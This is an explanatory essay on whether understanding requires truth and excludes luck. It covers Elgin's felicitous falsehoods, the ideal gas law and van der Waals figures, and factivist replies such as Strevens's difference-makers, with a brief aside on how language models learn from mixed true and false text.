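# Truth, useful falsehoods and luck in understanding

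## What does it mean to say that understanding requires truth or excludes luck?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related states of mind. Modern epistemologists have mostly focused on knowledge of single facts, such as that it is raining, and until recently they wrote little about understanding. Translators usually render the ancient Greek *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", as "knowledge", but several scholars of Plato and Aristotle now prefer "understanding", because both philosophers credited *episteme* only to people who could see how the parts of a subject fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), philosophers returned to the topic at the end of the twentieth century, largely through the work of Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig.

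These philosophers described understanding by comparing it with knowledge, which led to disputes about whether two restrictions on knowledge also apply to understanding. Knowledge requires truth, so nobody can know that Lisbon is the capital of Austria. It also excludes certain kinds of luck, so a person who merely guesses the right capital has a true belief but doesn't know it. The answers affect what people can get from simplified scientific models, abandoned theories, and books that are partly wrong.

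### Explaining one fire and understanding fire

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* includes a case from Duncan Pritchard in which a house burns down because of faulty wiring, but its owner believes an arsonist did it. The owner has an explanation, perhaps a satisfying one, but he does not understand why the house burned down, and few philosophers dispute this.

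The owner lacks understanding-why, which is understanding why some particular thing is so. *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (Khalifa 2013) holds that to understand why p, a person must truly believe that q explains p, for some q. Here p is the fire and q is the bad wiring. The belief is false if the house never burned, if the wiring was sound, or if the wiring was bad but lightning caused the fire. Pritchard's owner is right about the fire but wrong about its cause.

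Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject or system, such as combustion or Comanche history. An explanation of one fire is more or less either right or wrong, but an account of combustion can be mostly right and wrong in places, and teachers readily say that one pupil understands combustion better than another. Most of the argument over whether understanding requires truth therefore concerns objectual understanding.

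Both kinds require more than true beliefs. A student who has memorized a page of a textbook may know every fact on it but understand very little. Philosophers call the missing element grasp, which means seeing how the parts of a subject depend on each other, well enough to draw new inferences. A car mechanic who grasps how engines work can make sense of an engine she has never seen, and can work out how one part's failure will affect the rest. For the burned house, a fair test of grasp would be whether the owner can tell if a working circuit breaker would have prevented the fire. Alison Hills, who writes mainly about moral understanding, divides grasp of a reason into six abilities, including following another person's explanation, putting it in one's own words, and working out what would follow if the reason were somewhat different.

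Khalifa's account of grasp also requires that a person can reliably tell a correct explanation from its rivals, typically by asking what evidence each rival would have left behind and ruling out those whose evidence is missing. This is a sensible description of what good scientists do, but it counts against lucky understanding from the start, since anyone who could easily have accepted a false explanation fails the test. The weaker definition, on which grasp means seeing dependencies and reasoning from them, is the better starting point because it leaves the question of luck open.

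### Truth

A state is factive if one can be in it only when what one takes to be so is true. Knowledge is the standard example, while belief and hope are not factive. People sometimes use "know" for a false belief, as when someone just rescued from a forest says "I knew I was going to die", but epistemologists do not have that use in mind.

Three views of understanding differ over which of a person's commitments (the claims she believes or reasons from) have to be true. Strict factivism is the view that understanding consists only of true commitments. Moderate factivism requires the central commitments to be true, or approximately true, and allows peripheral ones to be false. Non-factivism allows even central commitments to be false, provided they are true enough for the purpose. Strict factivism is hard to accept as an account of understanding a whole subject, because it implies that an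 expert would lose her understanding of a field if she had one date wrong.

Much of the case against factivism rests on idealizations, which are assumptions people make deliberately while knowing they are false. For example, people calculating how fast an object falls in a vacuum near the ground normally ignore the pull of the Moon, the Sun and everything else except the Earth. The resulting figure, an acceleration of about 32 feet per second per second, is not exactly true of any falling object. Zagzebski holds that it nevertheless gives most people more understanding than the truth would, because the truth is vastly more complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin goes further and argues that no factive account can do justice to what science contributes to understanding.

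Even if some falsehoods can aid understanding, others must be ruled out. A conspiracy theorist can fit every event into a pattern, answer objections, draw new inferences, and still be entirely wrong. Wayne Riggs uses "intelligibility" for a coherent picture that makes sense to the person who holds it, whether or not it is true. Other authors call this subjective understanding. On Lynne Rudder Baker's account, knowing what something is and making reasonable sense of it is enough for understanding-why, which comes close to counting intelligibility as understanding. Her critics answer with a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes that he caused the fall. His friends and family humour him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers. If "reasonable sense" means sense to him, he understands why the stranger fell, which nobody wants to say. Baker could reply that the standard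 of reasonableness is higher, but the question would then be how much higher, and whether it can be met without truth.

A person also cannot always tell from the inside whether he understands something or only thinks he does. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, imagines someone who finds a refrigerator warm and its light off, notices that it is unplugged, and thinks he understands why it stopped. In fact a short circuit had stopped it, and somebody then unplugged it for fear of fire. Grimm uses the case against Zagzebski, who holds that understanding is transparent: a person cannot understand without understanding that she does. A defender might say that the person still understands that refrigerators need electricity. Grimm answers that this is also a claim about how the world works, and the person can no more check its truth from the inside than he can check the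 claim about the plug.

The refrigerator example gives us a strong reason to think that a satisfying story about something does not always amount to understanding it. The example does not count against the physicist who ignores the Moon, because she knows that the Moon pulls and could say roughly how little difference it makes. Grimm explicitly leaves idealizations out of his argument.

### Luck

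Philosophers have long observed that a lucky guess is not knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that a jury may reach a true verdict because of an advocate's clever speech or hearsay, and that such a jury does not know. Many philosophers concluded that the jury lacks justification, or good reasons, and before 1963 most epistemologists held that knowledge is justified true belief. In that year Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to this view.

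The second of them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* sets out, concerns a woman named Smith who has excellent evidence that her friend Jones owns a Ford. Jones has always owned one, Smith was with her when she bought the latest, and Jones gave her a lift in a Ford that same morning. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although she has no idea where Brown is. The inference is valid, since an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. But Jones has recently sold the car and was driving a rental, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but she does not know it, because the fact that makes it true has nothing to do with her reasons. Gettier's lesson is that reasons which make a belief probable without guaranteeing it cannot rule out every kind of luck.

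Some luck is harmless. A historian who stumbles on a decisive letter in an attic is lucky to have the evidence, but once she has read it she knows what it proves. Luck is harmful when, given how a person formed a belief, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true. Pritchard defines this kind of luck using possible worlds, which are ways things could have gone. On his account, a belief is lucky if it is true in the actual world but false in most of the nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way.

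He then separates two forms of this luck. The first is intervening luck, which comes between a belief and the fact that makes it true. Some authors call it Gettier luck. Suppose a man looks at a hall clock and correctly believes that it is ten past three, but the clock stopped at that time the day before. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a person takes a sheep-shaped rock for a sheep, and there happens to be a real sheep out of sight behind it. In both cases the normal connection between fact and belief has failed, and the belief is true by coincidence.

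Environmental luck is the luck of meeting a good source or a genuine case when misleading ones are all around. The classic example comes from Alvin Goldman, who got it from Carl Ginet. A driver with good eyesight sees a barn in a field in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to her, nearly everything else along the road that looks like a barn is a painted front, and any of those would have fooled her. Nothing went wrong in how she formed her belief, so no coincidence was needed to make it true. Most epistemologists say she does not know either, though the verdict is less firm than for the clock. Grimm thinks a good source in bad surroundings does sometimes give knowledge.

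Both forms of luck can also arise in cases of understanding. In the fire case, the owner may hear about the bad wiring from an impostor who happens to be right, or from the one real firefighter in a crowd of people dressed as firefighters.

### How five philosophers answer

The two questions come apart, as the positions of the best-known disputants make plain.

| Author | Does understanding require truth? | Can it survive intervening luck? | Can it survive environmental luck? |
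|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Yes, of central beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Pritchard | Yes; one can use an idealization without believing it | No | Yes |
| Grimm | Yes, for natural phenomena; leaves idealizations aside | No | Only where knowledge survives it too |
| Khalifa | Yes, as a ground rule for the debate on luck | No | At best in an inferior form |
| Elgin | No | Open | Open |

Kvanvig and Grimm agree that a false explanation gives no understanding, but they disagree about nearly every case of luck. Kvanvig thinks that once a person's beliefs are true, understanding depends only on something internal, namely how the person puts the pieces of information together. Where the information came from matters for knowledge but not for understanding. Grimm thinks it matters for both. People who agree about luck can also disagree about truth. Zagzebski agrees with Kvanvig that understanding tolerates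 the luck that destroys knowledge, but she does not require the beliefs to be true.

Elgin's cells for luck are open because her argument from science doesn't commit her to a view about luck. One could hold that a false central claim is compatible with understanding and still require the person to reach it by honest and careful inquiry. Khalifa's 2013 paper stipulates that understanding-why involves a true belief about what explains what, and it considers only environmental luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his later book among the works that deny that understanding can come from sheer external luck.

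The questions about truth and luck both bear on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, calls the view that it is "reductionism", and counts Grimm and Khalifa among its defenders and Kvanvig, Pritchard and Elgin among its opponents. Elgin rejects it because she thinks understanding can do without truth. Pritchard keeps the truth requirement and argues from environmental luck, so if the driver among the fake barns does know after all, his argument loses its main support while Elgin's is unaffected. Khalifa maintains in a footnote that understanding could fail to be factive and still be a species of knowledge, so giving up the truth requirement may not mean giving up reductionism.

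### Language models

Both questions also arise for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. In pretraining, developers adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a corpus, a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings to make its answers more useful or accurate. Researchers can then use a probe, a test that reads information off the model's internal states, instead of relying only on what it writes. A corpus usually mixes true and false statements without reliable labels, and pretraining rewards predicting either kind well. A model could therefore form a coherent picture of a subject that is false in its central claims, which raises the question about truth. It could also answer correctly only because the correct version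 happened to be more common in its corpus, which raises the question about luck.

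## Can a known falsehood be part of understanding?

Physicists derive the ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, by assuming that gas molecules exert no forces on each other. They know this is false. Elgin argues that they understand gases anyway, and that the false assumption is part of their understanding.

She made the argument in *True Enough* (2004) and *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), and at greater length in a 2017 book that shares its title with the first paper. It has four steps:

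1. Science gives people understanding of subjects such as gases, animal populations and markets.
2. Scientists get much of this understanding from models that contain claims they know to be false.
3. These claims are not scaffolding that scientists will take down once the science is complete.
4. Therefore understanding is not factive, because a person can understand a subject while some of what she accepts about it is false.

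Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, concludes only that understanding a subject cannot consist exclusively of true beliefs. Moderate factivists already agree, since they let peripheral claims be false. To refute them, Elgin needs cases in which falsehoods are central to the understanding. Elgin's 2017 book does make the stronger claim that an account can give understanding without consisting "exclusively or predominantly of truths" (quoted in Gordon 2019, *Elgin on understanding*).

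The first two premises are hard to deny. Population biologists suppose that a species has infinitely many members, so that chance has no effect on which genes spread. Economists explain car sales by supposing that buyers are perfectly rational. Most of the dispute is about the third premise and whether something true could serve the same purpose.

Elgin calls a falsehood of this kind a "felicitous falsehood", meaning one whose departure from the truth helps understanding. She does not want anyone to believe it. In *Replies* (2020) she explains that to accept a claim is to be willing and able to use it in inference or action when one's aims are cognitive. A physicist calculating a pressure can therefore accept that molecules exert no forces while believing that they do. In this way the gas case differs from Elgin's cases of people who are simply mistaken, such as a child who thinks humans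 descended from apes, or Copernicus, who thought the planets moved in circles.

### From a paint card to a gas

Elgin appeals to exemplification, the relation between a sample and what it is a sample of, to explain how a claim that is false of every gas can teach people about gases.

A paint card with a patch of blue on it is also rectangular, weighs a few grams and came from a particular printer. A customer attends only to the colour because she knows what paint cards are for. Potochnik, in *Catherine Z. Elgin, True Enough*, a review of the 2017 book, gives Elgin's two conditions: the sample must have the feature, and it must refer to the feature by having it. The card has its rectangular shape but does not refer to it, so a customer who expects the card's shape to tell her how her wall will look has misread the card.

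The ideal gas law is pV = nRT, where p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas in moles, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and R is a constant. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin describes reasoning with a model in three stages, which she takes from the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes. First, a physicist lets the model stand for a real gas, such as the gas in a sealed flask. The physicist then reasons within the model that if the temperature rises from 300 to 330 kelvin and the volume stays the same, the pressure must rise by a tenth. Finally, the physicist applies the result to the flask, treating the real gas as an ideal gas with some disturbances.

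If the gauge reading matches the model's prediction as closely as she needs, she has learned how pressure depends on temperature, and that forces between molecules play no significant role in this flask at this level of precision. She does not conclude that there are no such forces. She also does not draw every conclusion that logic permits. Elgin notes that pV = nRT implies that the thing in the flask is not a giraffe, but a competent user of the model does not draw such inferences.

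The comparison with paint is imperfect because the card really is blue, while an equation has no temperature or pressure. Potochnik asks whether all of Elgin's examples involve literally possessing a feature. Elgin could answer that the equation and the gas share a pattern of dependence between quantities. But if the gas really has that pattern, then what the physicist learns about it is true, and only the means of learning it was false. Factivists build their own explanations of idealization on this point, and Elgin makes this approach available to them in her 2004 paper, where she holds that felicitous falsehoods exemplify features they share with the facts.

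### One mole of carbon dioxide

How much harm the false assumption does depends on how tightly the gas is packed. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal law for two things it leaves out, the room that molecules take up and the attraction between them. For one mole it gives

p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

where b represents the volume of the molecules and a the strength of their attraction. The usual constants for carbon dioxide are about a = 3.64 litre² bar and b = 0.0427 litres, and at 300 kelvin RT is 24.943 litre bar.

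| Volume | Ideal law | Van der Waals | Ideal law higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 24.943/25 = 0.998 bar | 24.943/24.957 − 3.64/625 = 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 24.943/0.5 = 49.9 bar | 24.943/0.4573 − 3.64/0.25 = 40.0 bar | 25% |

At 25 litres the gas is near atmospheric pressure, and few people would care about a discrepancy of 0.4%. At half a litre the error would matter to anyone designing a gas cylinder, and it would be larger if the two omissions did not partly cancel. At that volume, the size of the molecules adds 4.7 bar to the ideal figure and their attraction subtracts 14.6 bar.

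The van der Waals equation is also an approximation. It treats molecules as hard balls and spreads their attraction evenly through the gas, so the 25% is the difference between two models rather than a measured error. Physicists can get as much precision as they like by adding terms to the virial expansion, pV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …, in which B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules and C from interactions among triplets.

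Scientists nevertheless keep the ideal gas law. Elgin thinks this is because the extra terms make no significant difference when the gas is thin, and mentioning them suggests to listeners that they matter. The practice is good evidence that scientists find the simpler law useful, but whether that usefulness amounts to understanding needs further argument.

### Limited minds and complicated causes

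Zagzebski defends ignoring the Moon when calculating how an object falls by appealing to the limits of human minds. Ignoring it also barely changes the result. The Moon's pull near the ground is only about three millionths of the Earth's, and rounding the acceleration from 32.2 feet per second per second to 32 makes an error more than a thousand times larger.

Potochnik reached a similar view in 2017, which Elgin summarizes as combining two facts, that nature is enormously complicated and that human minds are limited. One of Potochnik's examples is a drop of water forming at a tap. The water's shape, speed and curvature change continuously, and the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, are very hard to work with. But just before the drop breaks off, the neck of water is much longer than it is wide, so physicists can treat it as a vertical line. They can also ignore gravity. The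 solution to this simplified problem shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point.

Elgin accepts both of Potochnik's facts but thinks they understate the value of models. In her view, even if people could solve the full equations for every tap and every liquid, they could not see that gravity is irrelevant at the breaking point, or that one pattern holds for all these liquids, because the pattern emerges only when the details are left out. She makes the same case for the Lotka-Volterra model, a pair of equations for the linked rise and fall of predators and prey. It fits cheetahs and gazelles, starfish and molluscs, and even predatory lenders and borrowers. Fully accurate separate accounts of how each pair breeds and feeds would hide what the pairs have in common.

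This is a good argument for leaving things out, but a weaker one for saying false things. A mind without our limits could compare its exact solutions, notice the shape they share, and correctly record that gravity contributes almost nothing near the break. Elgin points out that every representation omits something, and that omission alone would not make a model a falsehood. Zagzebski's and Potochnik's appeal to human limits is easier to defend, and it supports most of Elgin's case because the dispute is about human understanding.

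Elgin also takes a more ambitious argument from the philosopher Paul Teller. The speed of sound in dry air depends on temperature, pressure and the mix of gases, all of which vary slightly from place to place, so no real sample of air has one exact speed of sound. Teller argues that scientists must pretend the air is uniform to give a speed at all, and he concludes that science consists of such idealizations. This goes too far, because a physicist can say that the speed everywhere in a room is between 340 and 350 metres per second, and this can be true. Tamer Nawar objected that Elgin had not shown that felicitous falsehoods are impossible to eliminate. In her 2020 replies she concedes the point, but answers that nobody currently knows how to eliminate them and that scientists show no inclination to try.

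### Could a truer assumption do better?

Yannick Doyle, Spencer Egan, Noah Graham and Kareem Khalifa offer the most careful defence of the third premise. In *Non-Factive Understanding* (2019), they hold that understanding is non-factive if there is a false claim that provides understanding of something when accepted, and if dropping it or replacing it with a more accurate claim would not provide better understanding. They call this last requirement the Parity Condition, and under it the falsehood only has to do as well as its more accurate rivals. Khalifa's earlier paper on luck assumed the truth requirement, but only for understanding-why.

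They also correct a confusion in the earlier debate. The ideal gas law itself does not refer to molecules, so a critic who defends the law's truth has not answered Elgin. The false assumption is in the derivation of the law from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of large bodies from the statistics of their particles.

The derivation starts from the partition function, Z, which adds up all the states the gas could be in, weighting each by e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the state and k is Boltzmann's constant. If the N molecules do not interact, each contributes separately, and the number of states open to each grows in proportion to the volume, V. Z is then V^N multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on volume. Pressure equals kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. The only part of ln Z that changes is N ln V, whose rate of change is N/V, so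 p = NkT/V. This is the ideal gas law, since Nk equals nR. If the molecules do interact, V^N must be replaced by an enormous sum over the positions of all the molecules at once, and the derivation cannot continue this way.

Doyle and colleagues credit the false assumption with four benefits. It makes the calculation easy, shows that forces between molecules are irrelevant to the law, helps to explain the law, and suggests new models. They illustrate the last benefit with liquid helium, whose atoms interact strongly. A model that treats it as a quantum gas without interactions predicts that it will change into an unusual state at 3.3 kelvin. In experiments, it becomes a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly predicts that a transition occurs.

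A factivist can reply that the virial expansion also yields the ideal law, because the interaction terms become tiny when the gas is thin, and that this derivation also shows why the false assumption works. Doyle and his co-authors answer that it needs an idealization of its own, in which the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity. That answer is weak if we want to explain why the law holds to within half a percent. With the carbon dioxide figures used above, B/V is about −0.004 at 25 litres, which is enough to explain the agreement without taking anything to infinity. Their better answer is that neither derivation is superior on all four benefits. The virial derivation shows more clearly why interactions don't matter, while the idealized one is easier and shows more vividly that they don't. Which is better overall depends on how much weight one gives each benefit. A physicist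 who has both derivations surely understands the law better than one who has either alone, and she still uses the false assumption in one of them.

An obvious objection to crediting a falsehood with explaining anything is that "The house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the wiring wasn't faulty" sounds incoherent. Doyle and his co-authors suggest that a ban on false explanations may apply to everyday talk but not to science, where people may use "explain" differently. Elgin's discussion of difference-makers, a notion she shares with the philosopher Michael Strevens, supplies a better answer. Wiring made the difference to whether the house burned, so an owner who is wrong about it will also be wrong about what would have prevented the fire. Forces between molecules make almost no difference to the pressure at 25 litres, so a physicist can ignore them and still correctly predict what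 happens when she heats the flask.

### Why not accept anything?

A view that allows false central claims has to rule out the conspiracy theorist's account, which is also coherent and useful to him. Elgin imposes several restrictions. According to her 2004 paper, theories that contain felicitous falsehoods have testable consequences, so the facts can count against them. If a physicist keeps using the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide at half a litre, her predictions will fail. The departure from truth must also be negligible for the purpose at hand. A body of accepted claims must be at least as reasonable as any available alternative, which requires more than coherence.

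Lisa Warenski tested the last requirement with the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York juries convicted of a 1989 attack they did not commit. She argued that the story in the newspapers seemed coherent to white New Yorkers. Elgin replied that seeming coherent is not enough, and that this story wasn't coherent. The police had coerced the confessions, the confessions contradicted each other, and the defendants could not have got from one crime scene to another in the time available. White New Yorkers also had access to the better account that Black New Yorkers gave.

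The reply works for that case, but partly because a better account was available. Someone in a closed community might hold a false theory that is the most reasonable one available there. To deny that he understands, Elgin has to rely on another of her conditions, that a felicitous falsehood gives access to real aspects of its subject, and not by accident. Her view therefore depends on the facts more than its reputation suggests, although it does not require every central claim to be true.

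### Better and worse understanding

Bengson (2020), in *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, objects that Elgin's view makes a range of simple comparisons of understanding impossible. To see why this might be a problem, suppose two students both use pV = nRT and get the right pressure for a thin gas, but one knows that molecules attract each other and the other thinks they don't. The first understands gases better. A factivist can explain this immediately, because more of what the first student takes to be so is true. If falsehoods can be just as good as truths, it is less clear why the first student's understanding is better.

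Elgin can say that the students have different attitudes to the assumption. She insists that people should know the status of what they accept, and that accepting a claim as true differs from accepting it as a felicitous falsehood. The second student will go wrong when the gas is compressed and will not know why, so Elgin can rank the two by what they can do with the law. Still, the first student has this ability because of a true belief that the second lacks. Bengson's objection does not show that every central claim must be true, but it does suggest that truth matters more for ranking people's understanding than for deciding who has any.

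Other comparisons have no simple answer, and Elgin's view fits these cases well. One biologist knows the Lotka-Volterra pattern across dozens of species, and another knows exactly how foxes and rabbits regulate their numbers in one valley. Elgin holds that depth and breadth of understanding trade off, so which biologist understands more depends on the question. Counting the truths each one knows would not settle it, since a student may memorize twenty terms of the virial expansion and still understand gases very little. *The truth about better understanding?* (Ross 2021) nonetheless defends a strictly factive theory against her arguments.

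### How true is true enough?

Elgin gives no fixed point at which a claim becomes true enough. She observes that philosophers already treat justification, reliability and belief as matters of reaching a threshold, and asks why truth should be the exception. Potochnik likes this argument but thinks one threshold is not enough. Users of the Lotka-Volterra model accept its assumption that predators have limitless appetites, although this is not even roughly true of any animal. But the model also includes the assumption that prey multiply exponentially when there are no predators, and it is of little use for species where that is not roughly right. Elgin could reply that the standard applies to the features a model exemplifies, and that appetite is not one of them. This seems right, but it means a user has to know which features those are before she can judge whether the model is true enough.

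The lack of a fixed threshold would be a fatal flaw if people could set one to suit themselves after seeing the result, but in the gas case they can't. Once a user decides to tolerate an error of 1%, the ideal law is accurate enough at 25 litres and not at half a litre, whatever she would prefer. For a lesson on why heated gas presses harder on its container, the law may be good enough even at half a litre, because the pressure does rise as it predicts.

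Potochnik's other complaint is harder to answer. Elgin requires the claims a person accepts to be consistent, but scientists regularly use models that conflict. The ideal gas model leaves out forces between molecules and the van der Waals model includes them, yet physicists apply both to the same gas. One answer in Elgin's replies is that felicitous falsehoods are good only within limits and do not combine. Physicists treat an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some problems and as a rigid shell for others, and they never put the two together.

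But if the physicist accepts each falsehood only within known limits, a factivist will say that she really accepts a truth, that for thin gases one can safely calculate as if there were no forces between molecules. Elgin replies that "as an idealization, pV = nRT" cannot replace the equation in a thermodynamic inference, and that "approximately pV = nRT" can replace it only sometimes. To work out a pressure, the physicist needs the equation itself as a premise. If understanding gases includes being able to draw such inferences, there is a good case that their premises are part of that understanding.

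## Can those who require truth explain why false models help?

Factivists can agree with Elgin that a physicist reasons from false assumptions when she calculates the pressure of a gas, but they deny that these assumptions are part of her understanding of gases. They give several accounts of why the assumptions help her, some of which conflict.

### Reasoning from a law without believing it

People can usually decide what to accept, meaning what to use as a premise in their reasoning, but not what to believe. A barrister can accept that her client is innocent and argue on that basis while privately doubting it.

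In 2007 Pritchard suggested, as a correction to Elgin, that scientists accept idealizations without believing them. But as Doyle and colleagues point out, Elgin had drawn the same distinction three years earlier. She needed it, because nobody can sensibly believe something while recognizing that it is false. Since both sides agree that scientists accept idealizations without believing them, the distinction cannot settle their disagreement.

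In *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Pritchard makes the stronger claim that the physicist does not even accept a falsehood. On his view, she accepts only that the ideal gas law is a useful tool for understanding actual gases, which is true. It is hard to see how this can be all she accepts, because to deduce that the pressure equals NkT/V, she has to assume that there are no forces between molecules, not just that it is useful to ignore them.

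Pritchard's notes point to a better answer, Roy Sorensen's view that scientific idealizations are suppositions. A mathematician who wants to prove that the square root of two is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one. She never believes this, but comes to believe that it leads to a contradiction. Similarly, the physicist supposes that molecules exert no forces and deduces a true conditional, "if there were no forces, the pressure would be NkT/V". She also believes, on separate evidence, that the pressure of a thin gas is close to that figure. Neither belief is false, although she still has to reason from a falsehood to reach the conditional.

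### The map and the streets

John Greco separates the object of understanding, the thing a person understands, from the vehicle, the representation through which she understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a map of Midtown Manhattan. When a visitor uses the map to learn how the streets are laid out, the map is the vehicle and the streets are the object. In the gas case, the vehicle is a picture of molecules that exert no forces and the object is the behaviour of real gases. A map-maker may draw the avenues too wide so that their names will fit, and the visitor can still learn the right route.

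The distinction between vehicle and object explains how a false vehicle can be useful, but non-factivists can use the distinction too. Doyle and his co-authors call the vehicle the "basis" of understanding, and they count understanding as non-factive because its basis can be false. The object here is a gas, which is neither true nor false, so it can't be what has to be true. Greco therefore needs to say which true claims the physicist ends up with.

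He answers that the false assumption is approximately true, as "it is three o'clock" is approximately true at 3:01. Doyle and colleagues object that the assumption about gases is not close to the truth in this way, because more than a few molecules in a gas interact. Ross raises a similar objection about biological models that assume infinite populations, since it is unclear how any finite number could be approximately infinite.

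Greco could reply that the small quantity is the effect of the forces. In the van der Waals calculation for a mole of carbon dioxide at 25 litres, attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by about 0.6%. The claim that the forces have no effect on the pressure is therefore close to the truth, even though the claim that there are no forces is not. This reply replaces the physicist's assumption that there are no forces with a claim about their effect on the pressure. Michael Strevens builds his account on claims of this kind.

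### Boyle's law without collisions

Under Boyle's law, pressure times volume is constant for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. Textbooks derive it by imagining a cubical box with sides of length L and volume V. A molecule of mass m moves towards one wall at speed v and bounces straight back, changing its momentum by 2mv. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V. For N molecules, pV equals Nm times the average of v². That average depends only on temperature, so pV is constant.

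The derivation requires each molecule to cross the box without hitting another one. In a real gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, a molecule hits others billions of times a second.

Strevens's explanation relies on difference-makers. In an example he takes from Wesley Salmon, a baseball breaks a window while the players shout. The shouts make the glass vibrate, so they are among the causes acting on the window, but they are not difference-makers because it would have broken without them. To find the difference-makers, Strevens starts from a full description of the causes, from which the event follows, and removes or loosens every detail he can while the event still follows. Whatever remains is a difference-maker. For Boyle's law, this procedure removes the collisions between molecules. Two colliding molecules exchange momentum and energy, but the totals do not change, so on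 average the gas pushes on the walls as hard as before.

One could now write an explanation that mentions only difference-makers and leaves out the collisions. Strevens calls this the canonical explanation. The textbook goes further and states that there are no collisions. According to Strevens, readers should take this to mean that collisions make no difference. In a passage that Ross quotes, Strevens writes that such an explanation "correctly represents certain actual factors as not making a difference".

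Strevens's account fits the figures for carbon dioxide well. By the van der Waals equation, compressing a mole at 300 kelvin from 25 litres to 12.5 lowers pV by only about 0.4%. Over that range, forces between molecules make no difference to whether the gas roughly obeys Boyle's law. Compressing it further, to half a litre, lowers pV by about a fifth, from 24.8 to 20.0 litre bar. The forces now matter, so setting them to zero would wrongly mark them as irrelevant, and a careful physicist switches to another equation. Strevens can therefore explain why the false assumption works and predict where it will stop working, which makes his the most convincing factivist account of the gas law.

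The account is a theory of explanation, however, and Insa Lawler points out that it needs an addition to become a theory of what is in the mind of someone who understands. Strevens assumes that scientists know how to interpret their models. Some students don't know how, and believe that gas molecules really never collide. Greco thinks that such a student understands only the model and not the gas. This seems too harsh, since the student may correctly expect the pressure to double when the volume halves, and know that this happens because the molecules hit the walls twice as often.

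### Is the falsehood only a convenience?

If setting the forces to zero only marks them as irrelevant, a physicist could apparently write "irrelevant" instead and lose nothing. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa argued in 2019 that an idealization's falsehood contributes nothing to understanding beyond convenience. Setting the forces to zero makes the statistical derivation of the gas law much easier, but the physicist comes to understand something true, that the pressure of a thin gas depends on its volume, its temperature and the number of molecules, and hardly at all on the forces.

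Khalifa also co-wrote Doyle and colleagues' defense of non-factivism, which uses the same law, but the two papers are compatible on the main point. Doyle and colleagues hold that a falsehood is valuable only as a means. For example, an idealization can highlight that a factor is irrelevant only if it really is irrelevant. They conclude that non-factivism is compatible with veritism, the view that true belief is the only thing with basic value in inquiry.

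Doyle and his co-authors count ease of calculation as a mark of understanding because a long calculation can hide the structure that produces the result, while Sullivan and Khalifa treat it as a mere convenience. An analogy with notation can support Sullivan and Khalifa. Multiplication is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones, and a child may notice patterns in Arabic numerals that she would miss in Roman, but the numerals are not part of what she understands about multiplication. The analogy is imperfect because numerals are not claims, whereas the physicist deduces her conclusion from her false assumption.

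Ross writes that Sullivan and Khalifa concede their opponents may find better examples than the gas law. Factivists therefore have to defend their view model by model.

### Truths drawn out of false models

Lawler holds that scientists extract accurate information from models they know to be inaccurate, and that their understanding consists of what they extract. The truths extracted from the ideal gas law would include how pressure varies with temperature in a thin gas. She and Sullivan have similarly proposed that a model can lead scientists to an explanation without being part of it.

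Ross defends the extraction view with a model from biology. The crows on Mandarte Island, off British Columbia, eat whelks, which are hard-shelled sea snails. They choose large whelks, drop them onto rocks from about five metres, and keep dropping the same one until it breaks. In the late 1970s, the researcher Zach worked out why this is efficient. Large whelks contain more calories and break more easily. Dropping them from five metres best balances the chance of breaking the shell against the energy spent flying. Each further drop is about as likely to succeed as the first drop of a new whelk, so a crow gains nothing by switching to a new one.

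Zach assumes in his calculation that crows fly only horizontally and that all of them use energy at the same constant rate. Both assumptions are false, since crows also climb, which is harder than level flight, and they differ in how much energy they use. Ross argues that these falsehoods play no part in what a reader learns about the crows. He thinks a reader who didn't notice them would learn nearly as much, so people can extract truths without meaning to.

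The example shows that false assumptions can lead people to true conclusions, but knowing those conclusions is not enough for understanding. Someone who had only heard that five metres is the best height would share one of the reader's true beliefs but understand much less, because the reader of the model can also see what would change the answer. For example, if whelks broke more easily, the best height would be lower. A factivist can and must include truths like this one to explain why the reader understands more.

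Those who require truth also have to decide which truths contribute to understanding. Elgin objects that if truth were all that mattered, people could do well by repeatedly adding two to a number, since each step yields another truth at almost no risk. Pritchard answers that someone who loves the truth prefers truths that put her in closer contact with reality over simply having more of them. Ross likewise says that only some true beliefs, such as those about causes, add to a person's understanding. These answers are reasonable, but they mean that truth is only one of the things that make a belief part of understanding.

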